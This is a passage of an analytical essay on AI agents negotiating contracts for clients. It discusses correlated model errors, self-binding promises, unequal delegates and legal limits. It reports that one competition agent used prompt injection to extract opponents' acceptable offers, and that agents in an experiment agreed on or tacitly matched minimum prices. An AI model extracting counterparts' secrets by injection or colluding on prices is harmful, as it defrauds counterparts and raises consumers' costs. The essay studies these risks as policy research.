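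Knowing a client for a long time helps a delegate less when the commitment is unlike anything she has done before. Three years of receipts show what she likes to eat and how she copes when money is short, but little about how she would feel in the fourth year of a job she could not leave, which she may not know herself. A delegate that knows her well also holds information that a counterpart would like to have. Zhang and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7 that a negotiator can do much better when it learns the other side's exact limits.

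Asking the client would catch many of the remaining mistakes. The man with two snowboards would have said no, but the agents in Project Deal never went back to their clients before closing a deal. In the nurse's case, suppose the chance that she will want to stay is 70%, and that when the promise would be a mistake she has a chance v of refusing it. The irrevocable promise is then worth

7,000 − 9,000(1 − v)

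on average, compared with £4,200 for the contract with a way out. She would have to refuse at least 69% of the bad promises for the irrevocable one to be the better choice.

People may not often refuse an AI agent's suggestions. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian news report from October 2026, describes an Anthropic experiment with 50 professional data analysts. Each used an AI agent to work out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand its advisory programme. The analysts made four choices between two reasonable methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent was not allowed to mislead anyone. The analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence.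 When the agent disagreed with a view an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

If the nurse gave way that often, she would refuse only 40% of the bad promises, and the irrevocable contract would be worth £1,600 on average. She would probably do better than that. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and an analyst lost little by deferring when both measures of a harvest were reasonable, whereas someone who hates small towns has a much stronger reason to object. Deferring to an AI agent can also be sensible, since analysts who worked with one finished faster and made fewer serious errors.

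When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes word for word, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments had come from. This is more worrying for the idea of approval, because a client who confirms that a contract is what she wants may likewise be repeating what her delegate told her about herself. She might even be satisfied with the result, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem.

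Part of the remedy is for the delegate to ask the client what she wants, and record her answer, before it recommends anything. She and anyone who reviewed the deal could then at least see whether a later recommendation contradicted her answer.

### Testing whether a delegate understands its client

The Project Swap researchers suggested certifying AI agents and testing whether they have understood their clients. According to Realtid, the researchers also point to American stockbrokers' duty to seek the best available price.

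A duty to seek the best price and a licensing exam would help ensure that delegates are competent and make an effort. A regulator could examine a model once and let everyone use it. But a delegate has to understand each client separately, so a model that understood the last thousand people might still misread the next one.

The ranking exercise in Project Swap is a reasonable starting point for such a test. The client would privately rank ten possible deals, the delegate would predict her ranking, and the examiner would count the pairs of deals that both put in the same order. But ten deals are too few to detect a modest degree of understanding. A delegate that ranked them at random would match the client on at least 28 of the 45 pairs about one time in five, and the average agent did slightly worse than that with books. An average of 61% across 201 people, however, is very unlikely to be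 luck. A certifier could therefore show fairly easily that a model tends to understand people, but would need many more questions, or a much higher pass mark, to show that it understood one particular person. With a pass mark of 36 pairs, only about one in a hundred delegates guessing at random would pass, but the average book agent would fail.

The test also needs questions that the client can answer well. A nurse can compare ten jobs by their pay, hours and distance from her family. She is much less able to rank ten kinds of lasting commitment she has never lived under. A delegate that predicted those rankings perfectly would only be reproducing her guesses. A certificate would therefore be most informative about everyday purchases and least about irrevocable promises. A regulator could reasonably let a delegate with a modest score buy and sell things its client can return, but not sign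 away rights she cannot get back.

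## Weaknesses shared by all delegates, in sovereign bonds and AI negotiation contests

A delegate that misunderstands one nurse may tie her to a town she hates, but a flaw in how a popular model reads contracts could harm a million clients at once. A delegate on the other side that ran on the same model would probably miss the flaw too. Highly paid human experts in the government bond market have already made a shared mistake of this kind.

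### A clause that hardly anyone could explain

Governments borrow from foreign investors by issuing bonds under long, standardised contracts. Leading law firms advise both the governments and the banks that sell the bonds. Most of these contracts contain a pari passu clause, which promises that the bonds will rank equally with the government's other unsecured foreign debts. This promise is clearly useful in a company's contracts, because a bankrupt company's creditors are paid in order of rank. A government cannot go through that kind of bankruptcy, so it is unclear what the promise adds to a government's contracts.

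On a narrow reading, the clause only stops the government from giving other debts a higher legal rank. On a broad reading, a government that pays some of these creditors what it owes them must also pay the others. The difference matters after a default, when most creditors agree to accept less and a few hold out. Under the broad reading, the holdouts can demand full payment whenever the government pays the creditors who compromised.

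In 2000 a Belgian court accepted the broad reading in a case against Peru. Elliott Associates, an investment fund, had bought Peruvian debt for little more than half its face value, and Peru paid the fund about $58 million rather than miss a payment on its other bonds. Lawyers made virtually no attempt to clarify the clause's wording in the vast majority of later contracts, according to the publisher's summary of Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott's *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction*, reproduced in Private Law Theory's *Gulati and Scott, The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2024). Gulati and Scott explain in the book that, in theory, lawyers should have rewritten the clause at once to protect their clients from the next bad ruling.

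Gulati and Scott drew on more than two hundred interviews to find out why. A review in Jotwell reports that most of the practitioners who designed and drafted these contracts could not coherently explain the clause's origin, purpose or meaning. Many told stories instead. *Origin Myths, Contracts, and the Hunt for Pari Passu*, by Weidemaier, Scott and Gulati, describes how lawyers use such stories to account for terms that nobody understands. Gulati and Scott's book takes its title from a lawyer whose firm had spent heavily on a computer system that let a junior colleague produce a bond contract in three and a half minutes. He thought a firm could not study such details and stay competitive.

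The clause later helped cause a second Argentine default. Argentina had first defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93% of the debt had swapped their bonds for new ones worth roughly a third as much. NML Capital, a subsidiary of Elliott, refused the swap. A federal judge in New York ruled that Argentina had broken the pari passu clause in the old bonds, partly because it had passed a law against paying the holdouts. In 2012 he ordered it to pay NML in full whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds. Argentina refused to pay NML, and the order stopped its bank from passing on interest to the new bondholders. In July 2014 the country defaulted on the new bonds, even though it was trying to pay their holders. It settled with the holdouts in 2016 for about $9 billion.

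Some investors welcomed the ruling because it made it harder for governments to avoid repaying their debts, and Argentina's own conduct had helped provoke it. But the bondholders who had accepted a large loss and then stopped receiving interest had not agreed to that outcome.

The lawyers' equal skill did not prevent this. Neither side had included the clause to trick the other, so neither had much reason to examine it, and both could be reassured by seeing it in every earlier deal. The replacement argument depends on good negotiators protecting their clients from each other, but here the danger came from a third party who read the contract years later.

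AI delegates might do better, because they can study every line with little effort. A delegate could ask what the clause would require if the country stopped paying, and insist on an answer. But a model learns what a normal contract looks like largely from existing contracts, so one trained on thousands of bonds with the same clause might well treat it as harmless.

A shared defect need not favour the richer party. Scott, Choi and Gulati (2024), in *Contractual Landmines*, study hidden contract flaws that one side later uses as leverage in a dispute. They think the risk of such a flaw helping the borrower is acute in liquid markets, such as those for corporate and government bonds. Consumers cannot rely on this, because the lender usually writes the contract.

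### The AI negotiation competition

The 180,000 negotiations between AI agents in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) came from a competition held in February 2025. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for AI agents and could test and revise them before the final round. In that round, each agent negotiated twice with every other agent over each of the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts involved several terms, so both sides could gain by giving way on different ones.

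An AI model scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and for dominance (firmness about one's own needs). An agent could score high on both. Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. In the rental and employment talks that ended in agreement, they earned fewer points than cold agents. Dominant agents got more out of the deals they made, but more of their talks failed.

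MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries. The designer of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents often walked away, and it struggled to get much. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all, but also to use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal, and it did well.

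These results are less reassuring for a client in trouble. Jared Curhan, an MIT professor and co-author, warns in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves. A lender could then use a ruthless agent on a borrower facing eviction without losing the deal, even if the same agent would lose deals with everyone else.

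The agent that used prompt injection to extract confidential information was among those that claimed the most value. Once its opponents had disclosed which offers they would accept, it pressed them whenever they proposed terms that were worse for it than those. A human negotiator would probably have recognised the request as improper. The trick left a bad impression, and the agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction. This hurt it in a competition that scored satisfaction, but would deter a lender less if it dealt with each borrower only once.

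The participants wrote only the instructions, and OpenAI provided access to the models. Opponents with very different strategies could therefore share a weakness that came from the models' tendency to follow instructions. But instructions could also offer some protection. The agent that earned the most points in the rental and employment talks reasoned at length before it bargained, and its designer had told it to keep that reasoning hidden.

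If two equally skilled delegates could extract each other's secrets, their clients would still not be equally exposed. The lender's secret might be that it would accept 9% interest instead of 11%, while the borrower's might be that she will sign anything by Friday.

The competition is old by the standards of AI, and newer models may be harder to fool. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), AI agents made decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the more capable Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The test measured whether agents noticed contradictions, so it is only indirect evidence about resistance to injected instructions.

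### Similar mistakes by different models

If delegates run on models from different companies, a flaw in one need not appear in the others. Several studies have tested how far this is true by checking whether models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement is expected, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, for people as well as models.

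Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two responses was better, and compared their choices with trusted answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were each right on 91 to 93% of one set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

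Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. Suppose a client's delegate and a second model each misjudge 8% of contracts. If their errors were independent, both would misjudge about 0.64% of contracts, and the second model would catch 92% of the delegate's mistakes. At 7.7 times that rate, both would misjudge nearly 5% of contracts, and the second model would catch only about four in ten of the delegate's mistakes.

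Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three older models on 568 questions about future events. He compares it with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But his measure exaggerates the similarity because it subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither was biased. The comparison with people is informative only if the studies of people used the same measure.

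Some pairs of models, however, may be much more independent than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that across 62 tasks the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 for a group of other models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sensibly concludes that counting companies is a poor way to measure variety, and that auditors should compare how the models behave.

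None of these studies used contracts, so nobody knows how often different models would overlook the same harmful clause.

### Agents that make the same choice

Delegates can cause trouble together even if none makes an obvious mistake. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. A single agent making repeated requests would have done little harm.

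Anthropic also put three to eight agents in a market where they sold the same product, had the same costs, and each tried to make as much profit as possible. When the agents could talk privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Much simpler programs can do something similar. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a 2019 paper in which Emilio Calvano and co-authors found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating.

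Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than these did, since they will have different histories and will not all be Claude. But if lenders' delegates behave similarly, that would weaken one of the best hopes for consumers, which is finding a better contract by comparing lenders. The Federal Trade Commission's rule on confession clauses rested partly on how hard it was to find a lender that did not use one. If each lender independently has an 80% chance of including the clause, a delegate that compares a hundred contracts will almost certainly find one without it. If one model makes a single choice for all the lenders, with the same 80% chance of including the clause, there is an 80% chance that all hundred contracts will contain it and the borrower's delegate will have nothing better to recommend, however well it reads them.

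Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Twenty firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest. If the rankings had been random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable for the job. When the researchers simulated a whole market, in which each firm could fill only one job, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better if every firm used the same model. The favoured applicants had several offers to choose from. But a worker with no other offers has a poor fallback in any negotiation she does get.

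### Why a shared flaw is hard to insure

Suppose a million clients each face a 1% chance that their delegate will accept a ruinous term that costs the client £20,000. If the failures are independent, 10,000 clients will lose that amount, give or take 100. An insurer that charged everyone £210 would collect £210 million to cover expected claims of £200 million, and would almost never run short.

Now suppose that all the delegates share a flaw that has a 1% chance of being triggered. If that happens, every client loses, and otherwise none does. The expected number of losers is still 10,000, and each client's risk is still 1%. But if the flaw is triggered, the insurer owes £20 billion and has only £210 million, just enough to refund each client's premium.

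Real delegates would fall somewhere in between. If n clients each have a probability p of failure, and r is the correlation between any two clients' failures, the standard deviation of the number who lose, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

√(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r))

Hossain and colleagues use the last factor to work out how many independent judges a group of similar ones is worth, by dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)r. The same calculation for the million clients gives:

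| Correlation between failures | Equivalent number of independent clients | Standard deviation of the number who lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | about 1,000 | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 | about 100 | about 9,950 |
| 0.56 | about 1.8 | about 74,500 |
| 1 | 1 | about 99,500 |

The 0.56 is only a comparison, since it describes models judging responses, not clients signing contracts. The lower correlations matter more here. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in most experiments, makes a million policies spread risk no better than a hundred independent ones, so signing up more clients would barely help.

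Insurers do cover some disasters that strike many people together. An insurer in Tokyo can pass part of its earthquake risk to companies that also insure against storms in Florida, because the two seldom happen at once. If people in both places use the same AI model, its flaws could cause losses in both at once, although insurers could still combine that risk with unrelated ones. Insurers could also limit what they pay, or leave the largest losses to the state. After the attacks of September 2001, many American insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share the losses. A government could do the same for AI delegates, but taxpayers would then carry a risk that the companies selling the delegates had created.

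### How a legal limit reduces the loss

A limit on self-binding reduces the damage from a shared flaw even if nobody knows the flaw exists. Suppose every delegate overlooks an unusual sentence that waives bankruptcy discharge. An examiner could have caught the flaw only by testing for that sentence, and an engineer could have fixed it only after finding it. A court that refuses to enforce any such waiver protects the debtor without needing to know why the delegate accepted it.

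Suppose the failure would cost each of the million clients £60,000 without the limit and £5,000 with it. The limit would cut the worst-case total loss from £60 billion to £5 billion. If the flaw has a 1% chance of being triggered each year, the limit saves each client an average of £550 a year, and is worth keeping, on average, if it costs them less than that in higher interest and lost opportunities. If the chance is only 0.1%, the limit saves each client £55, and a supporter of the replacement argument might reasonably prefer to do without it. However, most people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, and clients who cannot buy insurance against a shared flaw have more reason than usual to want the limit.

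The limit also makes searching for delegates' flaws less profitable. Without the limit, a lender can spend heavily to find a sentence that every delegate overlooks, because it can then use that sentence on a million borrowers.

Releasing clients from their contracts may shift some of the loss to other people. If the flaw made clients give something away for nothing, refusing to enforce the promise only denies the other side a windfall. But if it made them borrow money that they have since spent, discharging the debt passes the loss to the lenders, and a million bankruptcies could bring down a bank that had done nothing wrong. Lenders can usually prepare for this better than borrowers can, by holding reserves and limiting how much they lend through any one model, but they can make shared mistakes too.

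These limits also cover only certain promises. If a delegate sells its client's house for half its value, it has not waived any of her protected rights, so the law on self-binding would not help her.

A legal rule also applies to everyone, so a bad rule is a shared mistake too. One judge's reading of the pari passu clause threatened many contracts whose drafters did not have that reading in mind. A ban on waivers could likewise be wrong for most borrowers. But such a ban usually does steady harm, through more expensive credit and lost deals, which researchers can study and a legislature can correct. A flaw shared by delegates may do no harm for years and then ruin many people before anyone has measured it.

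### Using different models

Clients could reduce the risk by using more varied models. Hossain and colleagues found that the most capable models and smaller ones that anyone can download made much less similar errors, with an average correlation of 0.07. Combining six of the most capable models with five of the smaller ones gave about as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six capable models alone.

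The smaller models were also much less accurate. On these figures, a small model used as a check would disagree with a little over half of a capable model's mistakes, compared with four in ten for another capable model. But it would also disagree about 30% of the time when the capable model was right. That many false alarms may be acceptable for a contract that could restrict someone for years, but few people would put up with them when buying a phone.

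A variety of models is harder to achieve across a whole population. A client who chooses a less popular model slightly limits the damage a disaster would do to everyone, but she alone bears any drop in quality. Most people will therefore choose the model that seems best to them, and they may all choose the same one.

Giving delegates different instructions is an easier way to add variety. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They found that much of the measured similarity came from the models answering the same request, and that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. This is encouraging, but delegates that phrase their offers differently can still misread the same clause.

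### Correcting the flaw

Shared weaknesses can be corrected much faster in software than in bond contracts. The International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a new standard pari passu clause that ruled out the broad reading in August 2014, fourteen years after the Belgian decision and too late for Argentina. A developer that discovered a similar problem could correct a million delegates in a day.

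The correction would not change contracts that clients had already signed. If delegates sign 10,000 loans a day and the developer finds the flaw after sixty days, 600,000 loans already contain the bad term. Sixty days is optimistic for a waiver of discharge, which does no visible harm until borrowers start to become insolvent. An update that reaches everyone can also introduce a new flaw. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

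A repair can also seem more effective than it is. In *Public Symbol in Private Contract*, Gelpern and Gulati studied an earlier reform of government bonds meant to help creditors act together. Officials called it a triumph of market forces, and major press outlets welcomed it as a big advance against financial crises. But in over a hundred interviews with people in the market, few described the change as an effective response to financial crises.

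Delegates might warn one another before the developer noticed a problem. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but another of its experiments shows how a warning could go unheeded. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among individual members. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on the other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. So if one delegate in a thousand noticed a dangerous sentence, the other 999 might still sign contracts containing it.

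### Voiding the contracts afterwards

Courts or legislators could instead wait until a flaw appears and then cancel the contracts it produced. This is the most attractive alternative to a ban because it preserves useful commitments. The engineer who accepted a one-year restriction in return for training could still make a binding promise, and clients whose delegates had failed would get out of their contracts.

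Courts can already undo some contracts for mistake, but a delegate's error may not qualify. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades made by computer programs on a cryptocurrency exchange. After a fault at the exchange, one firm's program sold a currency at about 250 times its market price. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, but a majority of the court held that it had no right to do so. The buyers' mistaken belief would have mattered only if the seller had known about it. Because the programs ran as written, the court looked at what the seller's programmer had known when he wrote the software, and he had not known that anyone would make this mistake. By the same reasoning, a lender that did not know the borrowers' delegates were defective could probably keep its bargain.

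A legislature could write a more generous rule, but it would have to decide how serious a flaw must be and who should prove it. Every contract would also be less certain for honest counterparts, since it might later turn out that a defective delegate made it. A ban at least lets a lender know before lending which promises it can rely on.

Compensation on a large scale is possible. British banks eventually paid about £38 billion to customers who had been wrongly sold payment protection insurance, often many years after the sale. Money is a reasonable remedy for an unneeded insurance policy, but it would do much less for a million workers whose delegates had all signed away the right to quit. By the time a court released them, some would already have spent years in jobs they wanted to leave.

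## Unequal delegates in one market, in Project Deal

Delegates that are all alike can fail together, but in most markets some clients will have better delegates than others. Anthropic studied this inequality in Project Deal, the experiment in which one employee's agent bought him a second snowboard. The company ran it in December 2025 and published the results in April 2026.

Anthropic recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent then had $100 to spend in a market on the company's messaging system. The agents advertised more than 500 items and haggled without human help.

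Four versions of the market ran in parallel, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market was real, and all its agents used Opus. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants met afterwards to exchange the goods. Participants did not know which market was real, or how the markets differed, until they answered a survey.

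Chance decided who got which model in the mixed markets, so differences in results probably came from the models and not from the people. The last column shows how often a difference at least this large would appear if the models were really equally good:

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
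| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The average item sold for $20.05, so the better model was worth about an eighth of the price to either side. In the most striking case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. As in Project Swap, the model mattered more than the instructions. Asking for aggressive bargaining made no clear difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices of the people who wanted it.

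The participants were colleagues who had volunteered to trade small things they could easily keep. All the agents came from one developer, which has since replaced both models. The price estimates also compare only completed deals, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. The experiment is good evidence that a better model gets better prices in a friendly market, but it doesn't show how large the gap would be between a lender and a borrower.

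### Losses that clients did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. In the survey, participants also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

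That ranking is weak evidence either way, because chance would be an unlikely explanation only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. Some of the 11 may also have been right, since a person who gets the lamp she wanted may not mind having paid $3 too much for it.

Ordinary clients would have even less evidence, because they would see only one result. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. But the difference varied so much between items that one person would have to sell about 25 items through both models to detect it.

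Economists call a product or service a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. A client who thinks $38 was a fair price for her bike has no reason to change delegate or complain, so the delegate's developer keeps her as a customer, and a regulator that relies on complaints doesn't learn of the problem. Legal services are credence goods too, which is one reason for licensing lawyers and letting clients sue them for negligence.

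The same ignorance would matter much more with a waiver. A borrower whose delegate traded away her right to discharge her debts in bankruptcy for a quarter-point off her interest rate might be satisfied for years. If she later became insolvent, she would notice that she had lost the right, but might still not know that a better delegate would have refused the trade.

### Weaker models against stronger ones

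In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models haggle over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget. The researchers had two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, negotiate with each other, then compared the results with those when a weaker model replaced one copy. They tested three weaker models. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with one received 7 to 14% less. Because the sellers' costs were the same, their profits fell by a larger percentage.

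Workers sell their labor, so the larger loss for sellers is a little worrying, although a job is quite different from a used car.

The weaker models also made basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded its client's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then agreed to pay more than the listed price. The models Zhu and colleagues tested are now old, and cheap models have improved since.

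Liang and Xu, who studied patience, also paired stronger and weaker models. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship in their tests, made an average profit of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. The stronger model got more partly by holding out longer. These unequal pairs created about as much total value as equal ones, so most of what the weaker side lost went to the stronger side.

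When two models came from different companies, the better one did not always win. Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's flagship, kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to OpenAI's and Google's flagships. A seller who bought Alibaba's most capable model could still have had the weaker delegate.

### Why equal skill may not last

Most of the benefit of a better bargainer depends on the other side not having one. In Project Deal, using Opus raised a seller's price by $2.68 and lowered a buyer's by $2.45. If those effects simply add up, a deal between two Opus agents costs only 23 cents more than a deal between two Haiku agents. Now suppose that Opus costs each client an extra $1 per deal. Compared with a deal in which both use Haiku, the results are:

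| | Buyer uses Haiku | Buyer uses Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Haiku** | No change | Seller loses $2.45, buyer gains $1.45 |
| **Seller uses Opus** | Seller gains $1.68, buyer loses $2.68 | Seller loses $0.77, buyer loses $1.23 |

Each client does better by paying for Opus, whatever the other does, but if both pay, they are worse off than if neither had. The same reasoning applies when a better model appears, so the two sides are equally skilled only until one of them upgrades.

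This sum leaves out deals that only a better agent would find, which would be a real benefit rather than a transfer. Project Deal gives little evidence of such deals. The four markets produced 782 deals, or about 196 each, so the real market was not unusually busy even though everyone in it had Opus. In the mixed markets, Opus users may have made their extra deals in place of Haiku users.

A client can also buy advantages other than a better model. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who can afford many agents can try several approaches at once, although if the agents are nearly identical, each extra one adds less. A lender also has records of past negotiations that the borrower cannot buy, and these might show how long people in the borrower's position usually hold out. In *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a Business Times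 columnist expects a costly arms race between shoppers and businesses. Muse had offered to phone the columnist's internet provider and ask for a lower bill, while American retailers were already using AI to work out which customers would leave at a given price.

A platform can sometimes limit this competition by restricting what delegates may use. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) gives an example with invented payoffs. Two parties bargaining over a contract each choose a cheap or an expensive model, and one of them can also add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. When each party chooses what is best for itself, both use cheap models, one adds the tool, and each gets 3.90. Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, which would give them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform banned the tool, they would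 still choose cheap models, but their total payoff would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The party that could have used the tool would get 3.85 instead of 3.90, so it has a small reason to oppose the ban.

The race for better negotiators may stop by itself where extra skill is useless. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses can draw with the best player in the world, and haggling over a standard phone contract may be nearly as simple. Sharp and colleagues think a good-enough tier may suffice for most basic uses. Equal skill is least likely to last in long contracts with many terms and uncertain consequences, where self-binding promises usually appear.

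### Free and paid delegates

Free agents such as Muse mean that most people with a phone may soon have some kind of delegate, but its quality may depend on what they pay. In 2025 OpenAI offered a free version of ChatGPT and subscriptions at $20 and $200 a month, with more access to its stronger models at higher prices. Sharp and colleagues expect a similar pattern for agents, with basic systems widely available and better planning, reliability and tools reserved for people who pay.

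Even if everyone could afford the better delegate, it would not be worth the price to everyone. Suppose a delegate that costs $2,400 a year raises its client's pay by 1%. Someone who earns $300,000 gains $3,000, which more than covers the price, but someone who earns $30,000 gains only $300. An employer that negotiates a thousand contracts a year could spend a hundred times as much on its own delegate and still pay only $240 per contract.

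Many clients will also choose a weaker delegate because it is less trouble. *The Coasean Singularity?* describes users as weighing the quality of a decision against the effort saved. Choosing the easier option is sensible for a broadband bill but risky for a mortgage, and a person who uses one assistant for everything may not consider the difference.

The counterpart can weaken a good delegate by restricting its access. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how online platforms block or slow down outside agents, often secretly, and may steer users towards the platform's own agent. They want platforms to disclose how they treat agents and to restrict them only to prevent concrete harm. Without such rules, a client who has paid for an excellent delegate may get poor results and blame the delegate. Senator Mark Warner released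 a draft bill on agents' access in June 2026.

### Public delegates, minimum standards and labels

A government could give everyone a delegate or subsidise private ones. Sharp and colleagues discuss this as "universal basic agency", the idea that justice entitles everyone to an agent good enough to be useful, even if other people have better ones. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and leave the public dependent on that provider. A public delegate would also have a conflict of interest when its client negotiated a tax debt with the government.

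A decent public delegate would do more to prevent loss-making contracts than to equalise skill. In Liang and Xu's tests, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, against their instructions. Models in the middle group did so in only 0.6%. Moving clients from the weakest group to the middle one would therefore remove nearly all of these mistakes. But GPT-5-mini, a middle-group model, still did much worse than GPT-5.2 when the two bargained with each other.

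A minimum standard for private delegates would have much the same effect and cost the state less. But it could also take the cheapest delegates off the market and leave some people with none. People who aren't under pressure to sign may be better off with no delegate than with one that accepts ruinous terms.

Nobody in Project Deal knew which model they had, and labels showing each delegate's quality would help with that. A single rating could mislead, though, because Qwen3-Max would deserve a high score for general ability and a low one for selling. The counterpart should not see the label, because a lender that knew a borrower had a low-rated delegate would know to press that borrower hardest.

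Replaying the negotiation might be a more useful form of disclosure. After a deal, an auditor could rerun the talks with a stronger model and tell the client roughly what that model would have obtained. Anthropic did something close to this when it ran the same market four times. The auditor would need access to the counterpart's delegate, and could not be the developer of the client's delegate, which would profit from exaggerating the benefits of an upgrade. The replay would also have to happen before the client signed anything she could not undo.

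Another proposal is to let delegates deal only with others of similar ability, like weight classes in boxing. Pattison and colleagues mention this but do not expect an easy solution. A bank with a very strong delegate would have to keep a weaker one for customers who use free agents, or turn those customers away, which is cheaper.

### One mediator for both sides

Two clients could avoid having unequal delegates by sharing one AI mediator. Each would tell it privately what they wanted and what they would accept, and it would propose a deal. There is a precedent for using a neutral helper in British law, which lets a public conciliation officer replace a worker's own adviser in some disputes.

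The mediator removes the contest of skill only if both clients tell it the truth. A worker who would accept £30,000 has a reason to claim she needs £40,000, and a company with good advisers will probably know better than she does which false claims are safe. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem has no complete solution. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation private, and it is uncertain whether a trade would benefit them both, no voluntary system can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

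A mediator also has no duty to get the most for either client. This is acceptable when both can still refuse its proposal after taking advice. It is harder to defend when a promise would restrict one client for years, because nobody in the negotiation has the job of advising that client against it. The mediator's mistakes would also affect both sides.

### A law that depends on equal skill

Legislators might keep the protections but let a waiver bind when both delegates were equally skilled. A borrower with a weak delegate would keep her right to discharge, while one with a delegate as good as the lender's could trade the right for lower interest. California's rule on the choice of court is a rough precedent, since its protection ends if a lawyer represents the employee in negotiating the clause. But a judge can find out fairly easily whether a lawyer took part, and would find it much harder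 to compare the skill of two delegates.

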